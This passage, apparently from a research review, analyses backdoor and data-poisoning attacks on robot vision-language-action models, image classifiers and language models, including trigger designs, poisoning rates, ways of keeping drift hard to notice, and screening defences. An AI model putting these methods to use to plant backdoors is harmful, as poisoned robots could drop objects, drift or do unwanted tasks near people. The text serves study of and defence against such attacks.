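Some of the simulated results are also strange. On LIBERO's longest tasks, the poisoned version of ACT failed 51.7% of the time without the trigger (it succeeded 48.3% of the time), yet the reported attack success rate is 45.7%. If that rate is the share of attempts with the trigger that failed, the robot failed slightly less often with the trigger than without it. The same is true of Diffusion Policy, another model. The attack probably had no effect in these two cases. The evidence that it works is the attack success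 rates of 82–90% reported for other models and tasks.

Guo and colleagues also propose using the method defensively. The publisher of a robot dataset could include a secret starting position, then test whether another developer's robot responds to it. In the researchers' tests, the method ranked the correct secret position first among the candidates about 97% of the time. Such a match would be good evidence that the developer had trained on the dataset.

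### Performing one action

DropVLA targets only the command that opens the gripper. Many tasks use this command, so the attacker doesn't have to design a new poisoned movement for each task. The attacker also chooses when the gripper opens by showing the trigger at that moment.

Xu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA on 432 simulated demonstrations of ten tasks. In the poisoned demonstrations, a red dot appears in the top-left corner of the image while the gripper is holding something, and the recorded command changes from "closed" to "open". They changed eight consecutive steps because the model learns from overlapping sequences of eight actions, and changing isolated steps would have given it conflicting commands for nearly the same image.

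In the test, the dot appeared once the robot had lifted the object to a certain height. With 0.31% of the episodes poisoned, the gripper opened in time in 98.7% of attempts, after an average of 9 milliseconds of simulated time. When there was no dot, the poisoned models succeeded about 99% as often as the unpoisoned model. The results exclude attempts in which the robot never lifted the object. This is reasonable for measuring whether the trigger works, but it makes the attack look slightly more reliable than it would be in use.

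The dot in the image mattered far more than the word in the instruction. When Xu, Li and colleagues trained a model with both as triggers, removing the word made no difference, but removing the dot cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 1%. In a different set of LIBERO tasks, the models trained with the dot responded to it 96% of the time, while a model trained with only the word responded less than 1% of the time.

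The attack depended on the dot's position but hardly on its shape, size or transparency. Moving the dot to the centre of the image reduced the success rate of the dot-only attack from 99.5% to 0.5%, although the attack still worked 85.5% of the time with the dot in the bottom-right corner. The poisoned data had shown the dot only in the top-left corner, and the model had evidently learned the position along with the colour.

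### Drifting off course

Most current VLA models predict a sequence of future actions, called an action chunk, rather than one action at a time. The robot carries out the whole chunk before the model processes new images. Chunks reduce computing time and make movements smoother. They can contain ten actions or fewer in some models and a hundred in others.

SilentDrift exploits the time between looks. It applies to models that output relative movements, such as "2 mm to the left", rather than positions. The robot's position after each step is then its previous position plus the movement, so any errors in the movements add up. If the attacker adds a small offset $\delta_i$ to each of the $K$ movements in a chunk, the total error is

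$$E = \sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\delta_i$$

With an offset of 1 mm per step and a chunk of 50 steps, the hand ends up 5 cm from where it should be, which is enough to miss a cup. If the model instead measures the error after every step and corrects half of it, the error grows from 1 mm to 1.5 mm to 1.75 mm but never reaches 2 mm. In a model that outputs positions, an offset of 1 mm in every command produces an error of only 1 mm, however long the chunk is.

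A constant offset would start with a sudden jerk, which motion-checking software could notice. Xu, Shang and colleagues therefore increase the offset gradually, following the curve

$$S(\tau) = 6\tau^5 - 15\tau^4 + 10\tau^3$$

where $\tau$ goes from 0 at the start of the attack to 1 at the end. The curve is flat at both ends and has an average height of one half. An offset that grows along it to 2 mm over 50 steps therefore also adds up to about 5 cm. This makes the start of the drift smooth, but perhaps not the end. The published procedure adds the curve to the movements and stops when the offset is at its largest, so the extra movement may vanish in a single step.

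The attacker poisons only the last part of an episode, when the hand is within 15 cm of the object. At that point, a red dot appears in the images and the drift begins. Trained with one poisoned episode per task, a small model called VLA-Adapter succeeded 95.3% of the time without the dot. With the dot, it succeeded about 6.5% of the time, judging from the reported attack success rate of 93.2%. The result for π0, a larger model from the company Physical Intelligence, was almost the same.

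The attack became much more effective when Xu, Shang and colleagues lengthened the chunks from one action per look to four, which supports their explanation. When they showed the dot only in the last 5 cm, the drift had too little time to accumulate, and the attack usually failed to disrupt the task. A constant offset worked about as well as the smooth curve, so the curve only helps to hide the attack.

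The evidence that people wouldn't notice the drift is weaker. It consists of sample images and a plot of the hand's path. The paper's explanation also describes a drift of 5 cm, but elsewhere the paper lists the magnitude as 30 cm. If the hand really drifted that far, a person watching would probably notice.

### Carrying out another task

GoBA gives the attacker the most control. Its trigger is a box with a toxic warning label somewhere in the scene. If the user asks the robot to put the soup in the basket and the robot sees the box, it picks up the box instead and puts it on the right-hand side of the table. Zhou and colleagues also give the example of a kitchen robot picking up a knife and injuring someone, though they didn't test anything like that.

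GoBA took more work than the other attacks because human operators had to steer the simulated arm through the attacker's task to record new demonstrations. Bühler and Schutera edited existing recordings, and an attacker could add SilentDrift's offsets with a program. The new demonstrations in GoBA kept the same instruction as the ordinary episodes, so the model learned to ignore it whenever the box was in view. Zhou and colleagues mixed in about one such demonstration for every nine clean ones.

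The results fall into three levels: the robot touches nothing, tries the attacker's task, or completes it. The π0 model completed the attacker's task in 97.0% of attempts on average, and OpenVLA in 58.4%. In most of its other attempts, OpenVLA reached for the box but failed to pick it up or put it in the right place. Both models failed the user's task in nearly every attempt with the box in view, so counting only failures would have given them almost equal scores. Without the box, they did about as well as unpoisoned models, and often slightly better.

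The colour of the box made a large difference, but its size mattered little. Objects that were hard to grasp led to more failed attempts, as they would in an ordinary task, so the attacker has to choose a task that the robot can physically do and that a person can demonstrate well. In 97% of attempts, the box ended up in the chosen place, which shows that a few demonstrations can teach a complete alternative task and not just disrupt an existing one. However, the "physical objects" in the paper's title are simulated three-dimensional objects in these experiments, and a real box would also look different depending on the lighting and camera position.

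*AttackVLA* (2025) compares many of these attacks in one test framework and introduces a related backdoor. Its trigger makes the robot follow a long, preset sequence of actions, whereas GoBA's robot has to respond to where the box is. A fixed sequence might be easier to learn, but it would fail if someone had moved the objects.

### Attacks that need control of training

*BadVLA* (2025) is one of the best-known robot backdoors, and other papers often use it for comparison. It requires much more access than the attacks above because the attacker has to train the model directly. They first train the part that processes images, so that an image with the trigger produces very different internal features from the same image without it. They then train the model to do its normal tasks well on ordinary images. When the trigger appears, the rest of the model receives features it never learned to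 use, so the arm moves unpredictably instead of performing an action the attacker chose.

In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, BadVLA succeeded in 96.2% of simulated attempts with a patch as the trigger and 97.8% with a mug, by BadVLA's own measure of success. Zhou and colleagues say the attack requires full access to the model's design and weights, while *AttackVLA* classes it as data poisoning. Both descriptions have some basis, since BadVLA does put triggers into training images but also needs a special first stage of training. A volunteer who uploads a dataset couldn't carry it out, because nobody else's training run would include that stage.

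FlowHijack also starts from a model that the attacker has downloaded. An, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FlowHijack*, attack flow-matching models, which include π0 and SmolVLA. A flow-matching model starts with random noise $\varepsilon$ and moves it towards an action $A$ in small steps. In training, it sees mixtures of the two,

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

and learns to predict the direction $A-\varepsilon$, which leads from the noise to the action. The value of $\tau$ rises from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the finished action.

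An and colleagues change the training loss to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = 0.9\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BD}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mimic}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second trains the model to head towards the attacker's action when the trigger is present, but only while $\tau$ is below 0.4. The third keeps the size of the predicted changes normal, so the arm doesn't move suspiciously fast. The attacker's action can be a fixed pose or a slightly shifted version of the right movement. The triggers are things that belong in the scene, such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer.

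According to An and colleagues, the later steps amplify the early error, though this isn't inevitable. Suppose the noise puts a joint at 10°, the right action is 30° and the attacker wants 90°. Moving towards 90° until $\tau$ is 0.4 brings the joint to 42°. If the model had learned that 30° was the only right answer from there, the remaining steps would bring the joint back to 30°. The attack presumably works because the early steps set the general direction and the later ones mostly refine it.

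An attacker can put a backdoor in a flow-matching model without controlling its training. Three edited episodes were enough to do this to SmolVLA in the Lego experiment, and GoBA worked better on π0 than on OpenVLA, which outputs its actions as text-like tokens. These results contradict An and colleagues, who argue that attacks on older models, such as changing the recorded actions, don't carry over directly to flow matching, so an attacker has to corrupt the process that generates the movement. Controlling the training may still make the movements look more natural.

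The attacker in FlowHijack publishes the backdoored model as an improved version for others to download. The backdoor has to survive any fine-tuning by those users, and An and colleagues report that it survives further training on clean data. One popular model could affect many robots, whereas a poisoned dataset affects only those whose developers train on it.

### Results on real arms

DropVLA has the largest gap between simulated and real results. Xu, Li and colleagues tested the attack on a Franka, a seven-joint research arm, using a blue cube on the table as the trigger. With 4% of the episodes poisoned, about 13 times the lowest rate in simulation, the attack succeeded in 20% of 200 attempts. The cube stayed still, but its position in the image changed as the arm and camera moved, and the simulated tests had shown that position mattered. This could plausibly explain the lower success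 rate, but it is unproven because the real experiment also used a different model and trigger. The paper gives no figure for how often an unpoisoned arm dropped things in the same tasks.

Guo and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap between simulation and the real arm when they tested BadVLA. It made the real arm fail in 54–76% of attempts, depending on the task and model, compared with 80–89% in most of their simulated tests. They attribute this to changes in light, viewpoint and background, which affect a visible trigger but not one based on joint position. But they were comparing BadVLA with their own attack, so they had less reason to make BadVLA work well. Their attack did better on the real arm than in simulation, which is unusual and makes the lack of a test on an unpoisoned model more important.

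*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* provides a partly independent check by repeating four attacks with SmolVLA on two sets of recordings from a real arm. The researchers added the trigger to 100 recorded moments that the model hadn't trained on and checked whether the model's first predicted action was close to the attacker's.

| Attack | Cube sorting | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|
| State Backdoor | 86% | 74% |
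| BadVLA | 38% | 82% |
| DropVLA, first version | 38% | 73% |
| SilentDrift | 0% | 0% |

DropVLA's 73% overstates the trigger's effect, because the model also produced the attacker's action in 44% of the recorded moments without a trigger. SilentDrift may have failed because it depends on relative movements adding up, while SmolVLA, at least in the Lego experiment, outputs joint positions. A drift that starts near zero is also hard to detect in the first action of a chunk.

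No arm moved in these tests, so they couldn't show whether the robot would have recovered. The driving tests on recorded clips had the same limitation. For State Backdoor, the researchers also fed the model the trigger position at every step of a poisoned episode, regardless of the arm's actual position, although a real arm is in the trigger position only at the start. The paper includes photographs of a real arm swerving away from an object, but the researchers programmed those movements by hand to illustrate the idea and left testing a poisoned model on that arm for later.

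The Lego experiment and State Backdoor are the best evidence that poisoned data alone can reliably disable a real arm. Both used the same inexpensive arm and made it fail simple tasks. The high success rates for more elaborate attacks, such as making a robot drop an object at a chosen moment or perform a second task, come from simulation.

### Reinforcement learning

Some robots learn by reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. It has no recorded actions to copy, so an attacker has to get the wrong action rewarded. For example, they could raise the reward for letting go of an object whenever a red light is on. Ordinary training then teaches the robot that letting go is the best choice under a red light. This usually requires access to the simulator or the reward signal during training,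 which a data contributor doesn't have. Offline reinforcement learning is an exception, because the model learns from a fixed file of recorded situations, actions and rewards, which an attacker can poison much as they would poison demonstrations. The attack on a driving model that used the movements of nearby vehicles as its trigger was of this kind. Attackers may also need to change only a little of the training data. *BadRL* (2024) is a sparse, targeted attack on reinforcement learning, and *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* cites it in support of its warning that a backdoor can alter a robot's whole course of movement and cause unsafe contact or damage.

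## How much poison an attack needs and when published attacks fail

An attack that must poison 1% of the training data gets harder as datasets grow, while one that needs 300 poisoned examples doesn't. Whether an attack needs a fixed share or a fixed number can depend on how the developer trains the model and whether clean examples ever contain the trigger.

### A model with one adjustable weight

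A very small model shows why. Suppose a trained classifier sorts an image into one class if its score is positive and another if it is negative. Only one weight, $w$, can still change, and the classifier adds it to the score when the trigger is present. The attacker's images would score −1 without the trigger, but the target score for their false label is +1. To fit them perfectly, $w$ would have to equal the gap between these scores, $r = 2$. Clean images don't contain the trigger, so they have no effect on $w$.

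With $m$ poisoned images among $N$, the average squared error pulls $w$ towards $r$ with a strength of $m/N$. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which discourages a model from relying heavily on any one detail. If the penalty has strength $k$, training minimises

$$\frac{m}{N}(r-w)^2 + k\,w^2$$

and the best weight is

$$w = \frac{r\,(m/N)}{(m/N)+k}$$

If an attacker poisons ten of 1,000 training images and $k = 0.001$, $w$ is 1.82, so the trigger raises a score of −1 to 0.82 and the image changes class. If the attacker poisons ten of 100,000 images, $w$ is only 0.18 and the score stays negative, at −0.82. In this version of the model, success depends only on the poisoned share of the data, $m/N$, which must be above $k$ for $w$ to be above 1. The attacker therefore needs to poison more than 0.1% of the data, or over 100 images in the larger dataset.

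If the penalty shrinks as the dataset grows, so that $k = 1/N$, the formula becomes $w = rm/(m+1)$, which doesn't depend on $N$. Ten poisoned images then give a weight of 1.82 in a dataset of any size. Without any penalty, even one poisoned image would bring $w$ to 2 if training continued for long enough.

Clean, correctly labelled images that happen to contain the trigger pull $w$ towards zero, as a penalty does, and a larger dataset has more of them. If 0.1% of the clean images contain the trigger, ten poisoned images again give a weight of about 1.82 among 1,000 images and 0.18 among 100,000, even with no penalty. An attacker may therefore need only a fixed number of poisoned examples if the trigger is a nonsense word, but a fixed share of the dataset if it is a common object such as a mug.

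The length of training matters too. Suppose the developer goes through the data once, and each poisoned image closes 5% of the remaining gap between $w$ and 2. Then $w$ passes 1 after 14 poisoned images, however many clean ones come between them. If the training steps are smaller and each image closes only 1% of the gap, the attacker needs 69.

In a real network, clean examples can interfere with a backdoor even if none of them contains the trigger, because training on them changes many of the same weights that the backdoor relies on.

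### A proof for one poisoned example

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough for a backdoor attack. Earlier proofs for one example assumed an attacker who knew all the training data or its exact distribution. The new proof assumes an attacker who knows only general facts, such as the number of training examples, the maximum size of an example and the settings of the training algorithm.

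For a linear classifier, the training objective is

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert f\rVert^2 + C\sum_{i}\max\big(0,\,1-y_i f^{\top}x_i\big)$$

where $f$ is the list of weights, each $x_i$ is an example with the label $y_i$ (+1 or −1), and $C$ sets how much errors count against the penalty on large weights. The errors are added up rather than averaged, while the penalty stays the same. Dividing everything by the number of examples would turn the sum into an average and make the penalty shrink as the dataset grows, without changing the best weights. This is the case in which only the number of poisoned examples matters.

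The attacker picks a random direction in the space of possible inputs and supplies one example far along it. To trigger the backdoor, they add a multiple of that direction to an input. If the clean data doesn't vary in that direction at all, as with a pixel that is black in every image, the poisoned example only needs a length above $1/\sqrt{C}$. With $C = 1$, a length just over 1 is enough for a dataset of any size, and the poisoned classifier classifies clean inputs exactly as an unpoisoned one would.

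If the clean data does vary in that direction, the guaranteed length is

$$\rho > \frac{1}{2}\Big(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + 4/C}\Big)$$

where $n$ is the number of clean examples, $R$ is the length of the longest possible one, and $\tau$ limits how closely any of them lines up with the attacker's direction. Suppose $R$ and $C$ are 1 and $\tau$ is 0.01. With 1,000 clean examples, the poisoned one has to be about ten times as long as the longest clean one. With 100,000, it has to be a thousand times as long. The attacker still needs only one example, but it has to become more extreme as the dataset grows, and a photograph can't contain a pixel brighter than white.

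That length guarantees success in the worst case, but much less was enough in experiments. Peinemann and colleagues trained neural networks to separate vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. One poisoned example no longer than the longest ordinary image made the networks assign every patched test image to the attacker's class. But the patch added at test time was about four times as long as the longest ordinary image, so a real camera image probably couldn't contain it.

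Peinemann and colleagues did not examine whether anyone would notice the poisoned example, and their proof for neural networks requires very wide layers whose weights stay close to their random starting values. The proof therefore doesn't establish that one poisoned photograph could compromise a modern vision model, although a low poisoning rate alone doesn't rule out a backdoor.

### About 250 documents in language models

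The largest experiment on the number and share of poisoned samples used text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, roughly the amount that makes best use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. At 20 tokens per weight, the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

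Each poisoned document began with a passage from an ordinary one, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to make the model produce gibberish after the phrase. The researchers used 100, 250 or 500 of these documents and trained three models for each combination of settings. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, taking effect at a similar point in training. Among the models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so a fixed percentage would have been a poor guide to how many documents the attacker needed.

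A second set of experiments tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German. Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the rate. The model needed more poisoned examples in total when a single batch contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates to the model's weights.

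The number of poisoned examples needed also stayed nearly constant in fine-tuning. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, the language switch worked more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The size of the training steps mattered far more than the size of the dataset. With 1,000 examples, raising the step size sixteenfold cut the number needed from 90 to 20. A figure like 250 therefore depends on the behaviour and training procedure, and other attacks may need more or fewer.

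Some of Souly and colleagues' results suggest that a backdoor planted in a model's first training might not survive the later training that developers use to make the model helpful and safe, and none show that it would. When they put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success to nearly zero. As a stand-in for safety training, they also taught the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, which almost eliminated the backdoor's language switch. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor but did not remove it.

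Souly and colleagues call earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive later training inconclusive. Yiming Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors that made a model produce gibberish survived, while those that made it obey harmful requests mostly didn't. Hubinger and colleagues, also in 2024, found that backdoors survived more often in larger models, but they planted the backdoors after pretraining.

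The figure of 250 may not apply to images or robots. A document, a captioned photograph and a robot episode contain very different amounts of training signal. Vision models also often train on each image many times, while these language models trained on their data once. Bühler and Schutera call it an open question whether attacks on robot models also need a near-constant number of poisoned examples as datasets grow.

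*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) partly tested whether an attack's success depends on the share or the number of poisoned images. The researchers kept 1% of an image dataset poisoned while changing its size, so the number of poisoned images changed in proportion. Success should have stayed level if only the share mattered, and risen with dataset size if only the number mattered. They found no consistent trend across four attacks, and the ranking of two of the attacks changed with dataset size. This is good evidence against comparing attacks by percentage alone, but it doesn't show that a fixed number is enough, because the researchers did not hold the number constant while adding clean images.

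### Image attacks under changed training settings

Schwarzschild and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether image attacks work outside the conditions their inventors chose. They first reproduced four attacks in settings close to the original ones, then changed one thing at a time, running 100 trials per experiment. All four attacks keep the correct labels and hide the poison in altered pixels.

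Two of the attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, target a single picture. Convex polytope, Zhu's method from 2019, surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images. The other two attacks are backdoors. The hidden-trigger attack matches the poison's features to those of an image with the trigger, so the trigger never appears in the training data. The clean-label backdoor distorts images to make them harder to recognise, so that the network relies on a small patch instead. It succeeded 86% of the time in a setting like the original one. The table gives some of the largest drops for the other three attacks.

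| Change to the test | Attack | Original-style setting | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips and crops during training | Feature collision | 92% | 51% |
| Random flips and crops during training | Convex polytope | 88% | 19% |
| ResNet-18 in place of a small older network | Hidden trigger | 69% | 18% |
| Mirror image of the target photograph | Feature collision | 92% | 7% |

None of these changes was intended as a defence. Most developers flip and crop their training images anyway, and ResNet-18 was a more typical choice than the small network it replaced. The result with the mirrored photograph particularly weakens claims about physical attacks, because if flipping a picture of a car defeats the attack, a different camera angle probably will too.

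The attacks also did badly when the victim used a different network from the one the attacker had used to design the poison. Feature collision, convex polytope and the hidden-trigger attack then all succeeded less than 20% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair to convex polytope, because Zhu intended it for unknown networks and the benchmark designed its poison on a single known network.

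Some of the original results also depended on using overlapping data for the two stages of transfer learning, in which a developer adapts a network trained on one dataset to another. When Schwarzschild and colleagues used separate datasets, every attack except convex polytope became less successful. They also found that some supposedly clean-label images were badly distorted. One poisoned picture of a cat was no longer recognisable as a cat, so a human checker might well have rejected it.

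They then set standard conditions for comparing attacks, with random targets and pixel changes of at most 8 on a scale of 255. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, Bullseye Polytope succeeded every time when the attacker knew the victim's feature extractor, but only 10.5% of the time otherwise. Gradient matching, the method of Geiping and colleagues, had the best result for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, at 26%. Geiping and colleagues had reported 90% for a ResNet-18, but the benchmark averaged over several network designs and allowed smaller pixel changes.

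Later attacks have overcome some of these weaknesses. Gradient matching doesn't rely on a fixed feature extractor, and an attacker can adapt it to random flips and crops. Jian and Yang's attack on vision-language models worked on new photographs of the same person, which is a much harder test than mirroring one picture. Unfamiliar networks are still a problem for these attacks, even when the attacker designs the poison on several networks together.

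The benchmark doesn't cover attacks that change the label or caption. These attacks don't depend on tiny pixel changes that work only on similar networks, so they avoid many of the failures in the table. The road-sign backdoor and the poisoned web captions both worked this way. Someone who can write labels therefore has a more dependable attack than someone who has to hide the poison from a human checker, and success rates for hidden poison need more scrutiny.

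### Whole robot tasks at 1% poisoning

Attacks on robots can also fail because the attacker tries to make the robot do too much. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared backdoors that make a simulated robot carry out a complete second task. They replaced five of 500 demonstrations (1%) with poisoned ones and tested four VLA models on four sets of LIBERO tasks. In most sets, the backdoor was meant to make the robot pick up the trigger object, such as a cup, and put it on a plate or in a basket, although the robot had been instructed to do something else.

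They compared their method with GoBA and with BackdoorVLA-VT, a version of the AttackVLA backdoor that uses both an object and a phrase as triggers. The figures below are averages across all models and tasks.

| Attack | Completes the attacker's task with the trigger | Fails the user's task with the trigger | Completes the user's task without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 13% | 91% |
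| GoBA | 13% | 80% | 82% |
| BackdoorVLA-VT | 15.5% | 78% | 82% |
| New method | 78% | 93% | 87% |

The two earlier attacks had average success rates between 8% and 18% on individual models. The GoBA paper reported success rates of 97% on π0 and 58% on OpenVLA with about 10% of the demonstrations poisoned, but in this comparison the rates were 13% and 8%. The attacker's task and trigger object were different, so the lower poisoning rate may not explain the whole drop. The comparison also can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned demonstrations matters, because both fell together.

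The two earlier attacks may have performed worse than they could have. They lowered the robot's success at ordinary tasks by about nine percentage points, a surprisingly large loss from five poisoned demonstrations in 500. The GoBA paper had reported hardly any loss at ten times the poisoning rate. Part of the difference could come from the baseline, since Huang and colleagues took the success rates for unpoisoned models from published evaluations. For OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, they also trained the models for the earlier attacks from the original public weights but started their own method from a model already fine-tuned on clean demonstrations. Weaker training on ordinary tasks could have reduced both the robot's success at those tasks and its ability to finish the attacker's task.

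Five demonstrations were enough to make the robot approach the trigger object nearly every time, whichever attack Huang and colleagues used, but usually not enough to make it finish the task. On one set of tasks with OpenVLA-OFT, almost half of all GoBA attempts failed after the robot lifted the object but before it let go. A similar share of BackdoorVLA-VT attempts failed after the robot let go, because the object was not left stable on the plate.

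Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the training. The attacker adjusts the texture, size and position of the trigger object until an existing model responds strongly to it. The attacker then trains separate sets of extra weights on the clean and poisoned demonstrations, corrects updates that would harm normal performance, and merges everything into one model. A volunteer who contributes five recordings can't do this, so the 78% applies mainly to someone who supplies a finished model.

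Some of the method might still be useful to an attacker who can only contribute data. With OpenVLA-OFT on one set of tasks, the complete method had a success rate of 86.4%. The rate fell to 20.4% when Huang and colleagues kept the special training but used the original trigger object. It was 68.8% when they kept the improved trigger but trained one shared set of extra weights on the mixed data. An attacker could design an improved trigger using a public model and then contribute only recordings. However, the paper doesn't make clear whether this simpler version kept the special loss for poisoned demonstrations, so the 68.8% doesn't prove that such an attack would work.

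Huang and colleagues also tested their method on a real arm, a six-jointed AgileX PiPER, adding two poisoned demonstrations to 200 clean ones for each of four tasks. With a blue cup as the trigger, the arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 attempts and failed the user's task in 72. The poison can't account for all 72 failures, because the arm also failed the user's task in 32 of 80 attempts without the cup, and the researchers report no trials of an unpoisoned arm with the cup in view. The 46 completions of the attacker's task are stronger evidence that the attack worked, because an arm instructed to do something else is unlikely to put an extra cup on a plate by accident.

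### Why three episodes can be enough for a frozen arm

At about the same poisoning rate, three edited episodes stopped the Lego arm in all 90 attempts with the trigger word, while five full demonstrations rarely made a simulated robot complete a second task. The results differ because the attacks had very different goals. To freeze the arm, the model has to output the same six joint positions whatever the cameras show. Every frame of the three poisoned episodes is labeled with those positions, so the model gets hundreds of consistent examples of one simple rule.

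Carrying a cup to a plate requires different actions depending on where the cup, plate and gripper are, and five demonstrations cover only a few possible arrangements. Errors also build up across stages. If the robot always reaches the cup but has a 65% chance of success at each of four later stages, it finishes the task 18% of the time. With a 94% chance at each stage, it would finish 78% of the time.

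The best evidence for this explanation comes from Huang and colleagues' comparison. With the same models and the same five demonstrations, the two earlier attacks stopped the robot from doing the user's task about 80% of the time, but made it complete the attacker's task far less often. They would count as successful in the Lego experiment, which measures only failure. DropVLA also fits the explanation, since one or two poisoned episodes were enough to teach a simulated gripper to open, which is a single command. But none of these studies varied the complexity of the behaviour while keeping everything else the same. Souly and colleagues list the question as future work for language models.

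### From 3 episodes to 230

The estimate of 230 poisoned episodes for the LeRobot community collection used a rounded poisoning rate of 1%. The exact rate in the Lego experiment was 3 in 323, which gives 213 of the collection's 22,900 episodes. Both figures assume that an attack needs a fixed share of the data. If it needed a fixed number of episodes instead, three would be enough.

Whether the poison an attack needs is closer to a fixed number of episodes or a fixed share of the data depends partly on how long the developer trains. Suppose training takes 40,000 steps, each using 64 moments drawn at random from episodes of equal length. With 3 poisoned episodes among 323, the model trains on a poisoned moment about 24,000 times. With 3 among 22,900, that falls to about 335 times, and the attacker would need 213 poisoned episodes to reach 24,000. But if the developer trains for 71 times as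 many steps on the larger collection, so that the model trains on each episode as often as before, three poisoned episodes are again enough to reach about 24,000.

The word "!Imperio" presumably never appears in clean instructions, which helps the attacker. But the Lego data showed one arm doing one task, while the community recordings vary much more. A few edited copies of a single task might teach the model to freeze only in similar scenes, so an attacker might have to poison several kinds of recording.

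The order of training may matter even more. In the Lego experiment, Bühler and Schutera fine-tuned the model on clean episodes first and added the poison only in the last stage. Poison in the community collection would usually enter earlier, when a developer trains the general model, and users would then fine-tune it on their own clean demonstrations. The language-model results suggest that the later clean training could weaken the backdoor considerably. Huang and colleagues found a smaller effect. Their attack's success rate fell from 86.4% to 73.4% after 5,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, but they had controlled the training that planted the backdoor.

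The figure of 230 is therefore a rough guess. It could be far too high if a developer trains on the collection directly and for a long time, or too low if users fine-tune the model afterwards. A useful experiment would keep the number of poisoned episodes at three while increasing the clean data from 320 episodes to several thousand, then repeat the test with poisoned episodes fixed at 1% of the data. Researchers would also have to fine-tune each model on clean demonstrations before testing whether the trigger still worked.

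## Detecting poison and limiting its effect

A developer can look for poison before training, train in a way that limits how much a few examples can affect the model, or test and repair the finished model. Some robot defences also clean the camera images while the robot is running. Ordinary security helps too. In *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2023), Cinà, Grosse and colleagues recommend letting only trusted people change the training data, logging who changed what, and collecting data at varied times and places. A log lets a developer remove everything that a bad account contributed, though it doesn't reveal which data is poisoned. Logging suits robot recordings better than web crawls because the recordings come from identifiable accounts.

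### Screening images before training

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) describes a well-known screening method that finds poisoned images by how far they lie from clean ones in a network's feature space. A network with a backdoor has learned that the trigger is strong evidence for one class, so the trigger has a large influence on the network's features. Poisoned images can therefore lie far from clean ones in feature space even when the pixels look similar.

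The developer first trains a network on the whole suspect dataset, then examines one class at a time. The network turns each image $x_i$ in the class into a list of features $R(x_i)$. The developer subtracts the class average $\bar R$ and calculates the direction $v$ along which the images vary most. Each image gets an outlier score, which is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

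$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The developer then removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network from scratch on the rest. The number of images removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the developer expects.

Suppose a class has 95 clean images and five poisoned ones, each described by two features. The clean images are scattered around (0, 0) and the poisoned ones around (12, 0), both with a variance of 1 in every direction. The poison raises the variance of the whole class to about 7.8 along the first feature and leaves it at 1 along the second, so $v$ points along the first feature. The class average is (0.6, 0), so a poisoned image at (12, 0) scores about 130 and a clean one at (2, 0) scores about 2.

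With one poisoned image in 1,000, the variance along the first feature would be only 1.14. In a real class, the lighting or background could easily vary more than that. The direction $v$ would then follow the lighting, and the poisoned image might get a low score. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poison}}\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

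where the $\mu$ terms are the average features of each group, $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within either group, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class. With $\sigma = 1$, the averages have to be about 11 apart when 5% of the class is poisoned, and about 77 apart when 0.1% is. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but it shows why small amounts of poison are harder to find.

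Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark, to one class. In the worst of their main results, 57 of 250 poisoned images survived the screening, but the retrained network put only 2.0% of marked test images in the attacker's class, down from 74.2% and close to the 1.2% for an unpoisoned network. In most of the other tests, fewer than ten poisoned images survived. The method failed when they applied it directly to the pixels, so it needs the first round of training.

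The defender needs class labels, an upper limit on the amount of poison, and enough computing power to train twice. They also lose clean data. With a limit of 250 poisoned images, they would remove 375 images from each of the ten classes, because they don't know which class the attacker chose. At least 3,500 of those 3,750 images would be clean. Removing them hardly affected accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it could do more harm with a small dataset. An attack that needs very little poison can defeat the method. Feng and colleagues' faint trigger works at poisoning rates of 0.01% or less, which in CIFAR-10 would be at most five images, or 0.1% of one class.

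### What a detector has to assume

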